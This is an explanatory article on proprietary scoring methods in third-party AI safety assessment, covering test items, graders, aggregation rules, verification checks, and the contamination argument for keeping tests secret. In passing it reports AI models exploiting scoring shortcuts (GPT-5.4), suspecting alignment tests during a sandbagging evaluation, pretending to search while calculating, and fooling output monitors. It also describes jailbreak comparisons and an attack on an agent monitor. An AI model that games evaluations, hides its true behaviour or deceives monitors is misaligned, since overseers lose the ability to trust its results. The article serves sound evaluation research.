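# Proprietary scoring methods in third-party AI safety assessment and whether their results can be verified

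## How an outside assessor reaches a safety score

In third-party AI safety assessment, an outside organisation (the assessor) tests an AI company's model, or reviews how the company (the developer) handles risk, and publishes a score. The score may be a number, a letter grade, a ranking, or a pass or fail. Most of its readers are businesses choosing a product, investors, insurers and officials, and few of them could run the test themselves.

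Many assessors publish a score but withhold part of the method, such as the questions, the grading instructions or the weights. The method is proprietary if others would need the withheld part to recompute the score. How much a reader can conclude from the score depends a good deal on which part is withheld.

### Why outsiders do the scoring

Developers test their own models and publish many of the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, object that this leaves companies "checking their own homework", which has a poor record in other industries. They add that public information leaves out the exact conditions of a test, whether the result would hold elsewhere, and whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compared developers' reporting with that of outsiders and gave developers near-zero scores on environmental,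 privacy and labour effects. Interviewees said that developers hesitate to highlight risks and that nobody has a good test for most social effects.

A dispute in mid-2026 showed why a trusted outside assessor matters. The US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its model Fable 5, days after release. Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same thing and that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) took no side and complained that nobody had a neutral way to settle the matter. Insurers also find catastrophic AI risk hard to cover because they have no trusted third-party basis for judging it, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

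Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. This work still depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Several kinds of organization act as outside assessors. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities or for scheming, usually by arrangement with the developer. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run similar tests. Benchmark consortia such as MLCommons bring companies and academics together to agree on a shared test. Publishers of company ratings, such as the nonprofit Future of Life Institute with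 its AI Safety Index, grade the developer instead of the model. Commercial certifiers check a client's system against a written standard and sell the certificate.

Lawmakers may add more assessors. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit, surveys proposals for independent verification organisations (private bodies that would certify models), for a single testing body, and for government approval before release. Some of the demand for new assessors comes from distrust of the existing ones. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too close to the leading companies. METR, one of the groups criticised, says it takes no funding from those companies.

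### One score, stage by stage

In a hypothetical test, an assessor measures how often a chatbot helps people who ask it for help with a crime. The assessor writes 200 requests, of which 100 are about fraud, 60 about breaking into computers and 40 about poisons. It puts each request to the chatbot five times and marks each of the 1,000 answers safe or unsafe. It then announces that the chatbot passed with a safety score of 95.5.

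Official guidance on such work has begun to appear. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a draft that divides an evaluation into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of testing bodies from ten governments, builds on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives third-party evaluators more detailed advice. The Network's paper mainly covers tests of what a model can do and excludes refusal tests, but a harmful-request test has to go through the same stages.

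The assessor starts by defining the risk. The Network advises evaluators to write down precisely, and in advance, what they are measuring and what they are leaving out. In the example, the assessor has to decide whether a general account of how phishing works, of the kind newspapers print, counts as help with a crime. The three categories also leave out self-harm and political propaganda, among much else. If the assessor publishes only the title "harmful-request safety", a reader may well mistake a score about three crimes for one about harm in general. Publishing the definition has little downside for the assessor, since it reveals none of the questions.

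The 200 requests are the test items, which assessors have the clearest reason to hide. Items that an assessor keeps from the public and from developers form a held-out set. The usual worry is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. A model trained on these 200 requests may refuse all of them but comply with a new one. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. The poison questions raise another worry, because a well-informed question can itself teach something. Even the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which argues for maximum transparency in a piece that UK AISI summarises, makes an exception for sensitive chemical, biological and cyber datasets.

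Even if nobody cheats, readers can't check whether hidden items make a good test. The 40 poison requests might be 40 rewordings of one request, or half of them might be harmless. The International Network tells evaluators who borrow someone else's benchmark to inspect the items by hand where they can and to prefer varied ones, but readers of a score from a held-out set can't do either.

The assessor next chooses which version of the model to test, which safeguards to switch on, and how to word the requests. These choices can change the score a lot. The assessor might word each request plainly or use a jailbreak, a wording that gets a model past its safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave outside testers versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards for tests in biology and cybersecurity. More routine settings matter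 too. The International Network warns that different hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that answers vary even when the evaluator sets randomness to zero.

An assessor usually tries several ways of asking before settling on one. The Network says the items used for these trials must be separate from the items behind the reported result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final run, plus a handful for first experiments. With that split, the 200 requests would be the final-run quarter of a pool of about 800. The Network calls using the same items for both "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. An assessor can withhold its jailbreaks for good reasons and still disclose whether it kept the two sets separate.

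The assessor then grades the 1,000 answers using a person, a written rubric, another AI model, or a model applying a rubric. For example, 45 of the answers might be plainly unsafe, and another 30 might decline the request but then sketch a rough outline anyway. A lenient rubric passes those 30, giving a score of 95.5. A strict one fails them, which raises the unsafe total to 75 and lowers the score to 92.5. The assessor can withhold the rubric, the identity of the grading model, its instructions, and any record of how often it agreed with human graders. The Network asks evaluators to compare the model's grades with human grades on a representative sample. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether the count of 45 is right.

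The aggregation rule turns the marked answers into one number, and the choice of rule can decide the result. For example, the 45 answers marked unsafe under the lenient rubric might include 10 about fraud (2% of the fraud answers), 15 about intrusion (5%) and 20 about poisons (10%). They might come from 30 requests, only 5 of which drew an unsafe answer on at least three of the five tries.

| Aggregation rule | Unsafe share | Score out of 100 |
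|---|---|---|
| A request is unsafe if most of its five answers are | 5 of 200 = 2.5% | 97.5 |
| Every answer counts equally | 45 of 1,000 = 4.5% | 95.5 |
| Each category counts equally | average of 2%, 5% and 10% = 5.7% | 94.3 |
| A request is unsafe if any of its five answers is | 30 of 200 = 15% | 85.0 |

Each of the four rules is defensible. Counting every answer equally reflects the experience of a user who asks once, while the last rule reflects that of someone patient enough to ask five times, who is probably the person to worry about when the subject is poisons. The International Network similarly recommends averages for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk. Readers can't interpret a score of "95.5" unless the assessor also publishes the rule used to calculate it.

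A threshold then converts the score into a verdict. With the pass mark at 95, two of the four rules pass the model and two fail it. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range before they run the test. If the assessor never states when it chose 95, nobody can rule out that it did so after seeing 95.5. If the 200 requests are a random sample of all the requests the test stands for, the 95% confidence interval around 95.5 runs from about 93.8 to 97.2, which includes the pass mark. A verdict of "pass" also leaves out this uncertainty.

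The last step is the report. The Network advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and of the grader's decisions, along with the model version, code version and settings. An assessor could follow this advice fully and still publish only one line, because keeping these records doesn't require releasing them.

### Whose secret it is

A report may lack detail because it protects the developer's secrets rather than the assessor's. Developers keep confidential their models' trained parameters, training methods, internal safety records and unreleased models. Most of the debate over outside testing has been about how much of this an assessor should see. Proprietary scoring concerns what the assessor withholds from everyone else, namely the test items, the jailbreaks, the grader and the aggregation rule.

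A report can look the same whether the assessor or the developer withheld the material. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat the outputs of its unreleased models, and any work the assessor produced by using them, as confidential, and they require OpenAI's written approval before publication. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy. If the assessor in the example had tested an unreleased OpenAI model on those terms, OpenAI could withhold the 1,000 answers, but the assessor could apparently still decide whether to publish the 200 requests if it had written them beforehand.

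Who keeps the test items and grader secret also depends on the type of assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, distinguishes outside work that confirms a developer's own tests from work that applies the assessor's methods. The items and grader are the assessor's secrets when it uses its own test, but the developer's when the assessor reruns a developer's test, which requires the developer's exact prompts and scoring rubrics.

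Greater access lets an assessor see what the developer keeps secret, but it doesn't help a reader who cannot see the assessor's method. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, addresses both kinds of secrecy. The signatories want evaluators placed inside AI companies to have the access of a highly privileged employee and to be transparent about their methods, with redactions that are limited in time and made only to protect a short list of interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues ask for audit procedures that are transparent and reproducible "wherever feasible", and in the same passage ask for audit criteria to be protected against gaming, which means raising a score without improving what it measures. The tension between those two requests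 is one reason assessors use proprietary methods.

### Generating facts and analysing evidence

Buck Shlegeris, of the safety research group Redwood Research, sorts this work another way in a post on the forum LessWrong. Some assessors generate facts by running experiments, which might show, for example, that a model gave 45 unsafe answers out of 1,000. Others analyse evidence, judging what existing facts, many of them from the developer, imply about risk. METR does both. According to its website, in October 2026 it published reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk report and described how one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.

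Buck thinks people far too often conflate generating the facts relevant to an assessment with analyzing them. The two require different skills, and he expects that in the period of greatest risk, developers will report most of the relevant facts and third parties will need to generate only a small part. If he is right, most outside assessment will eventually be analysis.

He also describes a practice that either sort of assessor may adopt, which he calls "laundering", with an apology for how bad the word sounds. An assessor launders when a report's conclusion relies on facts the report does not state, for example by writing that things look fine on the basis of private facts. Stating a plain fact that readers must take on trust does not count. The hidden facts may belong to the company, as when a reviewer reads internal records and publishes only a judgement, or to the assessor. In the invented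 test, "45 unsafe answers out of 1,000" is a stated fact, but "This model is safe to release" relies on what the 200 requests were, so that conclusion is laundered if the assessor keeps them secret. The difference between the two statements is small, since a count of answers to unknown questions does not tell a reader very much.

Buck classifies 13 projects and proposals this way. Company secrets appear in both fact generation and evidence analysis. The assessor's own secrets appear in only two entries, tests for dangerous capabilities and attacks on the filters that block misuse, and both are fact generation. He concludes that assessors who analyse evidence launder either company secrets or no secrets at all.

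The pattern makes sense, since someone who only reviews a developer's risk report has no test questions to keep secret. But the sample is small, with only five rows of pure evidence analysis, one of which is a proposal. It also includes no benchmark consortium or commercial certifier, and a firm that sells its judgements would be the first place to look for a secret formula.

Buck's definition asks about unstated facts, so it does not cover weights, which are steps in the reasoning rather than facts about the company or the model. An index could publish all its evidence, hide how much each piece counted, and still pass his test, though no reader could recompute the grade. A similar problem can arise within a single score. In the harmful-request test, the items, set-up and grader produce the facts, and the aggregation rule and threshold interpret them. Even with all 1,000 marked answers, a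 reader could not tell whether the score was 97.5 or 85 without knowing the rule.

Buck's post gives an example of how much such a rule can matter. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies on safety, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind found the rating less credible as a result. The mark reflected a decision about how to treat missing evidence, and a reader who didn't know about that decision would take it as a finding of weak security. Even an assessor that runs no tests could keep such a decision secret, and one that sells ratings would have a motive to, because competitors can easily copy a published formula.

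## What it takes to verify a score

A reader who doubts the score of 95.5 on the harmful-request test could check it in five ways, each of which requires the assessor to disclose something different.

| Check | What the checker does | What the assessor has to disclose | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | Works out the score again from the recorded answers | The answers, the grader and its marks, and the aggregation rule | Arithmetic slips, dropped results, wrong marks, convenient weights |
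| Rerunning | Puts the same items to the same model again | All of that, plus the items, model version and settings | Lucky runs, misreported set-ups, invented results |
| Independent test | Writes a new test of the same risk | A precise definition of the risk and of a failure | Unrepresentative or leaked items, quirks of one grader |
| Inspection | Reads the items, logs and marks in confidence | Everything, but only to a trusted reviewer | Whatever the reviewer looks for and recognises |
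| Comparison with outcomes | Waits to see how the model behaves in use | The score, its date and what it predicts | A test that fails to predict real behaviour |

When an assessor's method is proprietary, the public usually cannot recompute the score or rerun the test. Outsiders can still build an independent test or compare the score with outcomes, since neither requires seeing the test items, but the results are much harder to interpret.

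### Recomputing the score

Recomputing a score takes little work, and it matters because the weights given to each hazard category can by themselves reverse a verdict. Suppose an assessor tests two models for three hazards and fails any model with an overall violation rate above 4.5%. Model A's violation rates in the three categories are 2%, 8% and 1%, and model B's rate is 4% in each.

| Weights | Model A | Model B |
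|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.67%, pass | 4.0%, pass |
| 25/50/25 | 4.75%, fail | 4.0%, pass |

The assessor can produce the second row without retesting either model, by giving the middle category half the total weight. Model A's score becomes 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.75%, so it now ranks as less safe than the other model and fails a limit it had passed.

Model B scores 4.0% whatever the weights. If the middle category has weight *w* and the other two share the rest equally, Model A scores 1.5 + 6.5*w* percent. A falls behind B once *w* exceeds about 38% and fails once *w* exceeds about 46%. A reader can work this out from the six category rates without knowing the assessor's weights, and the rates don't reveal any test items.

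There is no known correct set of weights to check a safety score against. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished levels of severity, of which 14 gave a principled reason for the levels. They suggest multiplying each failure rate by how common such requests are in real use. In their figures, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of hate and toxicity requests and 2.2% of self-harm requests. Hate and toxicity requests are also nearly three times as common, so the estimated exposure is about six times as high. But a rare request for a poison recipe may matter more than a thousand insults, so weighting by frequency is a value judgement too. Disclosing the weights lets people debate that judgement but won't settle it.

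Others can regrade a model's answers if the assessor releases them along with the marks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) did this in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* with five public safety benchmarks and 13 open models. They recorded each answer once and had all five benchmarks' graders mark it. On the questions from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own grader marked 97% of answers unsafe, while the other four marked about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. The harshest grader counted almost anything that looked like an answer as unsafe, while the most lenient required specific harmful details.

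Changing the grader also shifted the unsafe rates more than changing the questions did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 versus 0.099. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this suggestive, given the sample of only 13 models. If the result holds up, an assessor that publishes its questions but not its grader may be withholding the part that affects scores more.

Regrading also has limits. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an unchanged AI grader marked the same answers to a chatbot benchmark twice. The total moved by about a point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. A checker should therefore expect to roughly match the total, but not every mark. The grader may also become unavailable. *CARE-MH* (2026) could not fully reproduce a published mental-health benchmark because the proprietary models that had graded it were no longer available. Newer models gave the same answers lower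 scores.

### Running the test again

Rerunning the model can expose a lucky run or a fabricated result, but it requires the exact settings, which published results rarely include. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting from a minimal list. The missing settings were usually the limit on answer length and the randomness setting. For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both developers and outsiders, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied about 17% of them.

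Few people attempt the comparison, and 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. Where several parties had reported results, 7.2% of the pairs differed by more than the project's 5% threshold, but the results differed by that much in about half of 181 sets from different organisations. How often reruns disagree therefore seems to depend heavily on which results one counts. Developers' own comparisons have a similar weakness. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that developers reran the rival models under one set-up in 8 of them and copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere in 22.

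The settings also include the model's budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the top of that range. A checker who reran the test on a tenth of the budget could get a much lower score even if neither side made a mistake.

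### Why a reproducible score can still be invalid

A score is reproducible if others can obtain it from the same items, grader, aggregation rule and model. It is valid if it measures what the assessor claims it measures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an assessor who defines unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Everyone could reproduce that score, but it would not measure safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the more common failure, in which a benchmark's scores are reproducible but it leaves out much of what it should cover.

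Real tests have subtler versions of the problem. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, includes questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on BBQ's accuracy score matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. A developer could therefore raise its bias score by improving its model's reasoning, and rerunning the test would confirm the improvement.

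Contamination has the same effect. If a model trained on the 200 harmful requests, a rerun would reproduce the inflated score.

### Testing the same risk another way

An independent test could catch both problems, because its author starts from the risk and writes new items. If two good tests of the same risk rank models the same way, a reader can have more confidence in both.

Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for refusal, bias and unsafe content detection often agreed weakly with other benchmarks on the same subject, with correlations that were frequently near zero or negative. They warn against concluding that the tests are bad, since "bias" may cover several different things. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that different benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud (an average correlation of 0.84) and adult content (0.85), but much less similarly on hate, harassment and violence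 (0.39), political campaigning (0.37) and privacy (0.29). If an outsider's ranking on fraud differs from the assessor's, there is therefore probably a problem with one of the assessments, whereas a difference on privacy may only mean that the two define privacy differently.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain why the numbers can differ so much. They study the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which an attacker gets the model to comply. They argue that two such rates can be meaningfully compared if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each measured rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

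Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example of incoherence from a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31% on the same model. The comparison gave the winning method 392 tries at each request and used the most promising answer, but gave the losing method only one try. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. They liken the unequal comparison to judging one drug by two-year survival and another by three-year survival. They also asked a Llama 2 model plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

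Measurements can be invalid even when they are meant to capture the same quantity. One study's 160 "harmful" requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the study's ten requests about politics and judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be fine in two. A model that gives useful answers to such requests gets a worse safety score.

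Grader errors can also make equally safe systems score differently. If the true success rate is *α*, and the grader counts a share *TPR* of real successes and a share *FPR* of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is *TPR* × *α* + *FPR* × (1 − *α*). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true rate of 50% and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the grader catches 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Readers can't detect this problem if an assessor reports only its grader's overall accuracy.

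An outsider's result can contradict a proprietary score without either side having made an error. To tell whether one of them has, the outsider needs to know how many tries the assessor allowed, how it counted a success and how often its grader made mistakes on each model. The assessor could publish all of this without revealing any of its questions.

### Inspection by a trusted reviewer

Some errors can be found only by reading the records. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A rerun with the same automatic scoring would presumably have given about 13 hours again.

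OpenAI gives another example, from Apollo Research's test of whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose. The model answered correctly, but reviewers who read its reasoning found signs in 52% of the samples that it suspected its alignment was being tested. Someone who saw only the answers would have trusted the result too much.

A score is auditable if a trusted reviewer can inspect the method and records even though the public can't. Auditing is the only one of the five checks that can cover every stage of a secret method. It also moves the reader's trust from the assessor to the reviewer, who may be careless or too friendly with the assessor. Assessors may reduce the trust required by using secure hardware and cryptographic commitments.

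### Comparison with later outcomes

The most direct way to check a safety score is to see whether models with good scores turn out to be safer. Investors can judge credit ratings this way because borrowers eventually repay or default. AI assessors have much less evidence of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

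OpenAI has tried the check on its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and used graders to count how often it misbehaved. After release, they applied the same graders to real traffic. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecast got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The forecast was furthest off for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, where the real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

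This is a better test than most safety scores face, but the same grader counts the outcomes in real traffic, so it would still miss any kind of harm that it missed before release. Williams and colleagues showed that outsiders can make rougher but still useful forecasts from a public collection of old chats. These were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from private data. But only the developer has the traffic needed to check an outsider's forecast.

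Checking a score against real outcomes mostly fails for catastrophes. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. Waiting to see whether harm occurs is also an unacceptable way to validate a bioweapons test.

### Two firms with the same grade

Two firms that grade models from A to E could both give the same model a B, even if one tests carefully and the other draws letters from a hat. What could a reader observe to tell the firms apart?

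The grade doesn't help, and a polished report isn't much better, since the second firm can write one too. A longer list of grades would help, because the firms would agree by chance on one model a fifth of the time, but on all ten models only about once in 10 million tries. If two long lists were identical, a reader would have reason to suspect copying.

A developer can learn the most by sending the firms models whose grades should be related in a known way. It could submit the same model three more times under other names. The careful firm should repeat its B, give or take some noise, while the random firm would have only a 1 in 125 chance of repeating its grade all three times. The developer could also submit each of five models twice, once with its safeguards and once without. The random firm would give the unprotected version the lower grade in all five pairs only about 1% of the time.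 Neither test requires the firm to disclose anything about its method.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results suggest that the safeguards trick would work on real tests. Three of their 13 models had been altered to stop them refusing requests, and two of those three stayed among the four least safe under every combination of questions and graders used for ranking. Models in the middle moved much more, and one finance model shifted by nine places. Passing would show that a firm isn't guessing, but not that it can tell a B from a C.

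One can test an AI grader in a similar way. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) checks whether a grader gives the same verdict after someone paraphrases or translates the input, a test that requires no answer key. The graders it tested were less reliable on subjective criteria and on nuanced harms.

These tricks expose random grading, but a firm that consistently measures the wrong thing can pass them. If the second firm graded models on general intelligence instead of safety, it would still give a model the same grade each time. To detect the error, the reader would need an independent test, an inspection of the records or a history of outcomes.

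### The evidential inversion

In most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure when a claim matters more. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the reverse is often true of safety claims about the most capable models, and they call this an "evidential inversion". They rate the reproducibility of ordinary image-recognition results as high, general knowledge tests as moderate, and pass rates on safety benchmarks as low. They rate outside testers' reports on weapons risks as "minimal", because these typically contain prose but no protocol, and broad conclusions about systemic risk as "near zero".

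Vishwarupe and colleagues support this with several kinds of evidence. Developers averaged 40 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. Chouldechova and colleagues show that published comparisons can be invalid, and another study found that models could give dishonest answers that fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tried. Vishwarupe and colleagues also discuss Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by two outside bodies. They regard this as the most cooperative disclosure they could observe, but key sections of the risk report were redacted, and third parties could not reproduce the safety claims.

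The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, not a measurement across a sample of claims, and other data fit them only partly. Reuel and colleagues found that settings were missing for nearly all results, including those from low-stakes tests. They also found that independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks, where developers were the only source for 0.8% of results, compared with 15.1% for tests of AI agents. The inversion therefore looks more convincing for weapons testing and overall verdicts of "safe enough" than for benchmark scores. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that part of it has an innocent cause, because the materials behind the most important claims can be dangerous to publish.

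They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require authors to list every such safety claim and state exactly which system they tested and under what conditions. Each claim would fall into one of three tiers:

- **Public:** The authors release the prompts, code, grading rules and model version, and the claim gets full support.
- **Controlled:** The materials are too sensitive to publish, but a confidential panel examines them. The claim gets strong but qualified support.
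- **Restricted:** Not even a panel can see the materials. The authors may mention the result as context but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. One is that sensitive material can't be released, and they reply that confidential review doesn't require release. Another is that testing conditions may differ from real use, and they reply that a statement of scope at least makes the difference traceable. Because a panel might leak or become too close to the companies, they propose fixed terms, access logs and recusal for conflicts of interest. The remaining two objections are that companies might not need a conference's approval and that they might stop submitting papers. The reply is that companies seek the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers learn something about a claim when the company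 can't satisfy even a confidential panel.

The objections about companies seem the hardest to answer. Developers and assessors publish many of their safety scores on their own websites, which a conference does not control. The panel would also start with at most five papers a year. But even without a conference, a buyer or regulator could require any assessor to limit its claims to what others can check.

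### Auditable but not contestable

Inspection by the proposed panel may also do little for someone who disputes a result. A score is contestable if an affected party has enough information to show an error and can bring the challenge to someone able to correct it. Under the proposal, five to seven reviewers would see the prompts, grading rules and individual marks, while the public would get a statement of 200 to 500 words. In an invented example, the reviewers notice that the AI grader disagrees with most human graders on about 8% of a sample, and that the comparison with the danger threshold ignored this.

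If a rival developer believes its model was graded unfairly, the statement wouldn't include the marks it needs to prove this. The proposal extends the conference's appeals process to disputes over which tier a claim belongs in, but only for the paper's authors. Although the score would be auditable, the rival couldn't contest it without a legal or contractual right to do so.

Publishing everything doesn't guarantee that errors will be corrected either. Anyone can check a public benchmark, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that two of the ten political questions in one were harmless. But the published scores stay as they are unless somebody has the authority and the duty to correct them.

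## Secrecy to prevent gaming and misuse

The usual defence of a secret safety test is that developers would game a public one. The argument has four premises:

1. Published test items end up in training data.
2. Training on them raises a model's score without making the model safer.
3. Keeping the items secret prevents this.
4. Preventing it is worth more than the checks that outsiders lose.

Researchers have good evidence that contamination occurs and affects scores, although most of it comes from maths tests. Secrecy prevents less gaming than assessors might hope, and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends on which part of the method they hide and for how long. Assessors who test for biological or hacking skills can also argue that publishing their questions could help an attacker.

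### Do published items reach the training data?

Developers train models on text from much of the public web, so anything an assessor posts there may end up in the training data. This is difficult to confirm because most developers don't publish that data.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, examined the models themselves for signs that they had been trained on benchmark problems. They used two public sets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and MATH (competition level). Each has a training part, which developers may use to train models, and a test part, which they should not. They had ChatGPT reword the problems, then measured how well each model predicted the original and reworded text. A model that predicts the original much better has probably been trained on it.

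About half of the 31 open models checked showed signs of having been trained on the benchmarks' training sets. There was less evidence of training on the test sets. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly continued the text at every point tested in 223 GSM8K training problems, 67 MATH training problems and 25 of the 5,000 MATH test problems (0.5%).

The method compares a model's familiarity with the two parts, so it may not distinguish a model that saw both from one that saw neither. Using the training parts isn't cheating, and OpenAI reported doing so for GPT-4. Xu and colleagues mostly object that developers rarely document it. Their results are from 2024 and cover models that are now old. They still support the premise as a statement of risk, since an assessor who publishes test items can't assume that developers avoided them and can't easily find out whether they did.

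The risk is probably greater for some safety tests than for maths. Xu and colleagues distinguish leaks of questions alone from leaks of questions with their answers. A maths problem is not much use for training without its solution. In a harmful-request test, though, the desired answer is always a refusal, so anyone who has the 200 requests already has the answers.

### How much contamination raises a score

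To measure the effect of a leaked test, researchers have to train the same model with and without it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this with the MATH test problems in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test into the training text.

Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to the maximum. The test is about 1.4 million tokens long and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text.

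The models had memorised the solutions without learning any maths. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero at every level of contamination.

Even a small leak had an effect that didn't appear in the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the text of the correct solutions. They fitted a curve to estimate the lowest loss that a model not trained on the test could reach with unlimited computing power. Almost all the models trained on even one copy of the test had a lower loss than that. The estimate extends the curve far beyond the models they trained, so the result is better evidence that a single copy has a detectable effect than that it lowers loss more than unlimited computing power would.

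The effect of a leak also depends on what training the developer does afterwards. Longer training on fresh text reduced the effect. Extra training on the legitimate MATH training problems improved predictions of the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than ten copies, but worsened them for models that had seen more, apparently because those models forgot some of what they had memorised.

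Raising the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words, from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. An assessor could use this as an easy check for memorised answers without access to the training data. It might not work well for refusals, because a refusal may be only a dozen words long, and memorised solutions of up to 100 tokens survived the higher temperature much better than solutions of 400 tokens.

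These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment covers one maths benchmark. Larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies, but a current model is also trained on far more text, which would dilute a leak. The figure of 100 copies therefore can't be assumed to hold for a commercial model. Evidence from larger models comes from tests that researchers rewrote. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a team that wrote new problems to match GSM8K and found that accuracy fell by up to 13% for models in the Phi and Mistral families.

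High scores alone are weak evidence of contamination. Axios quotes Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, who suspects that companies may be training on a benchmark if every model scores 95% on it. But the models may also have become good at the task.

The direction of the error also depends on the kind of safety test. Training on the items of a refusal test makes a model look safer than it is, while training on those of a dangerous-capability test, such as a set of virology questions, makes it look more dangerous, which few developers would want. To game a capability test, a developer would have to train its model to fail those questions. The contamination argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for refusal tests.

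### What a held-out set does not stop

An assessor can keep its test items off the web, but it has to show them to the model, which the developer usually runs on its own servers. According to Axios, outside testers often share a single access point with a usage cap, so a developer could presumably easily tell their traffic from everyone else's.

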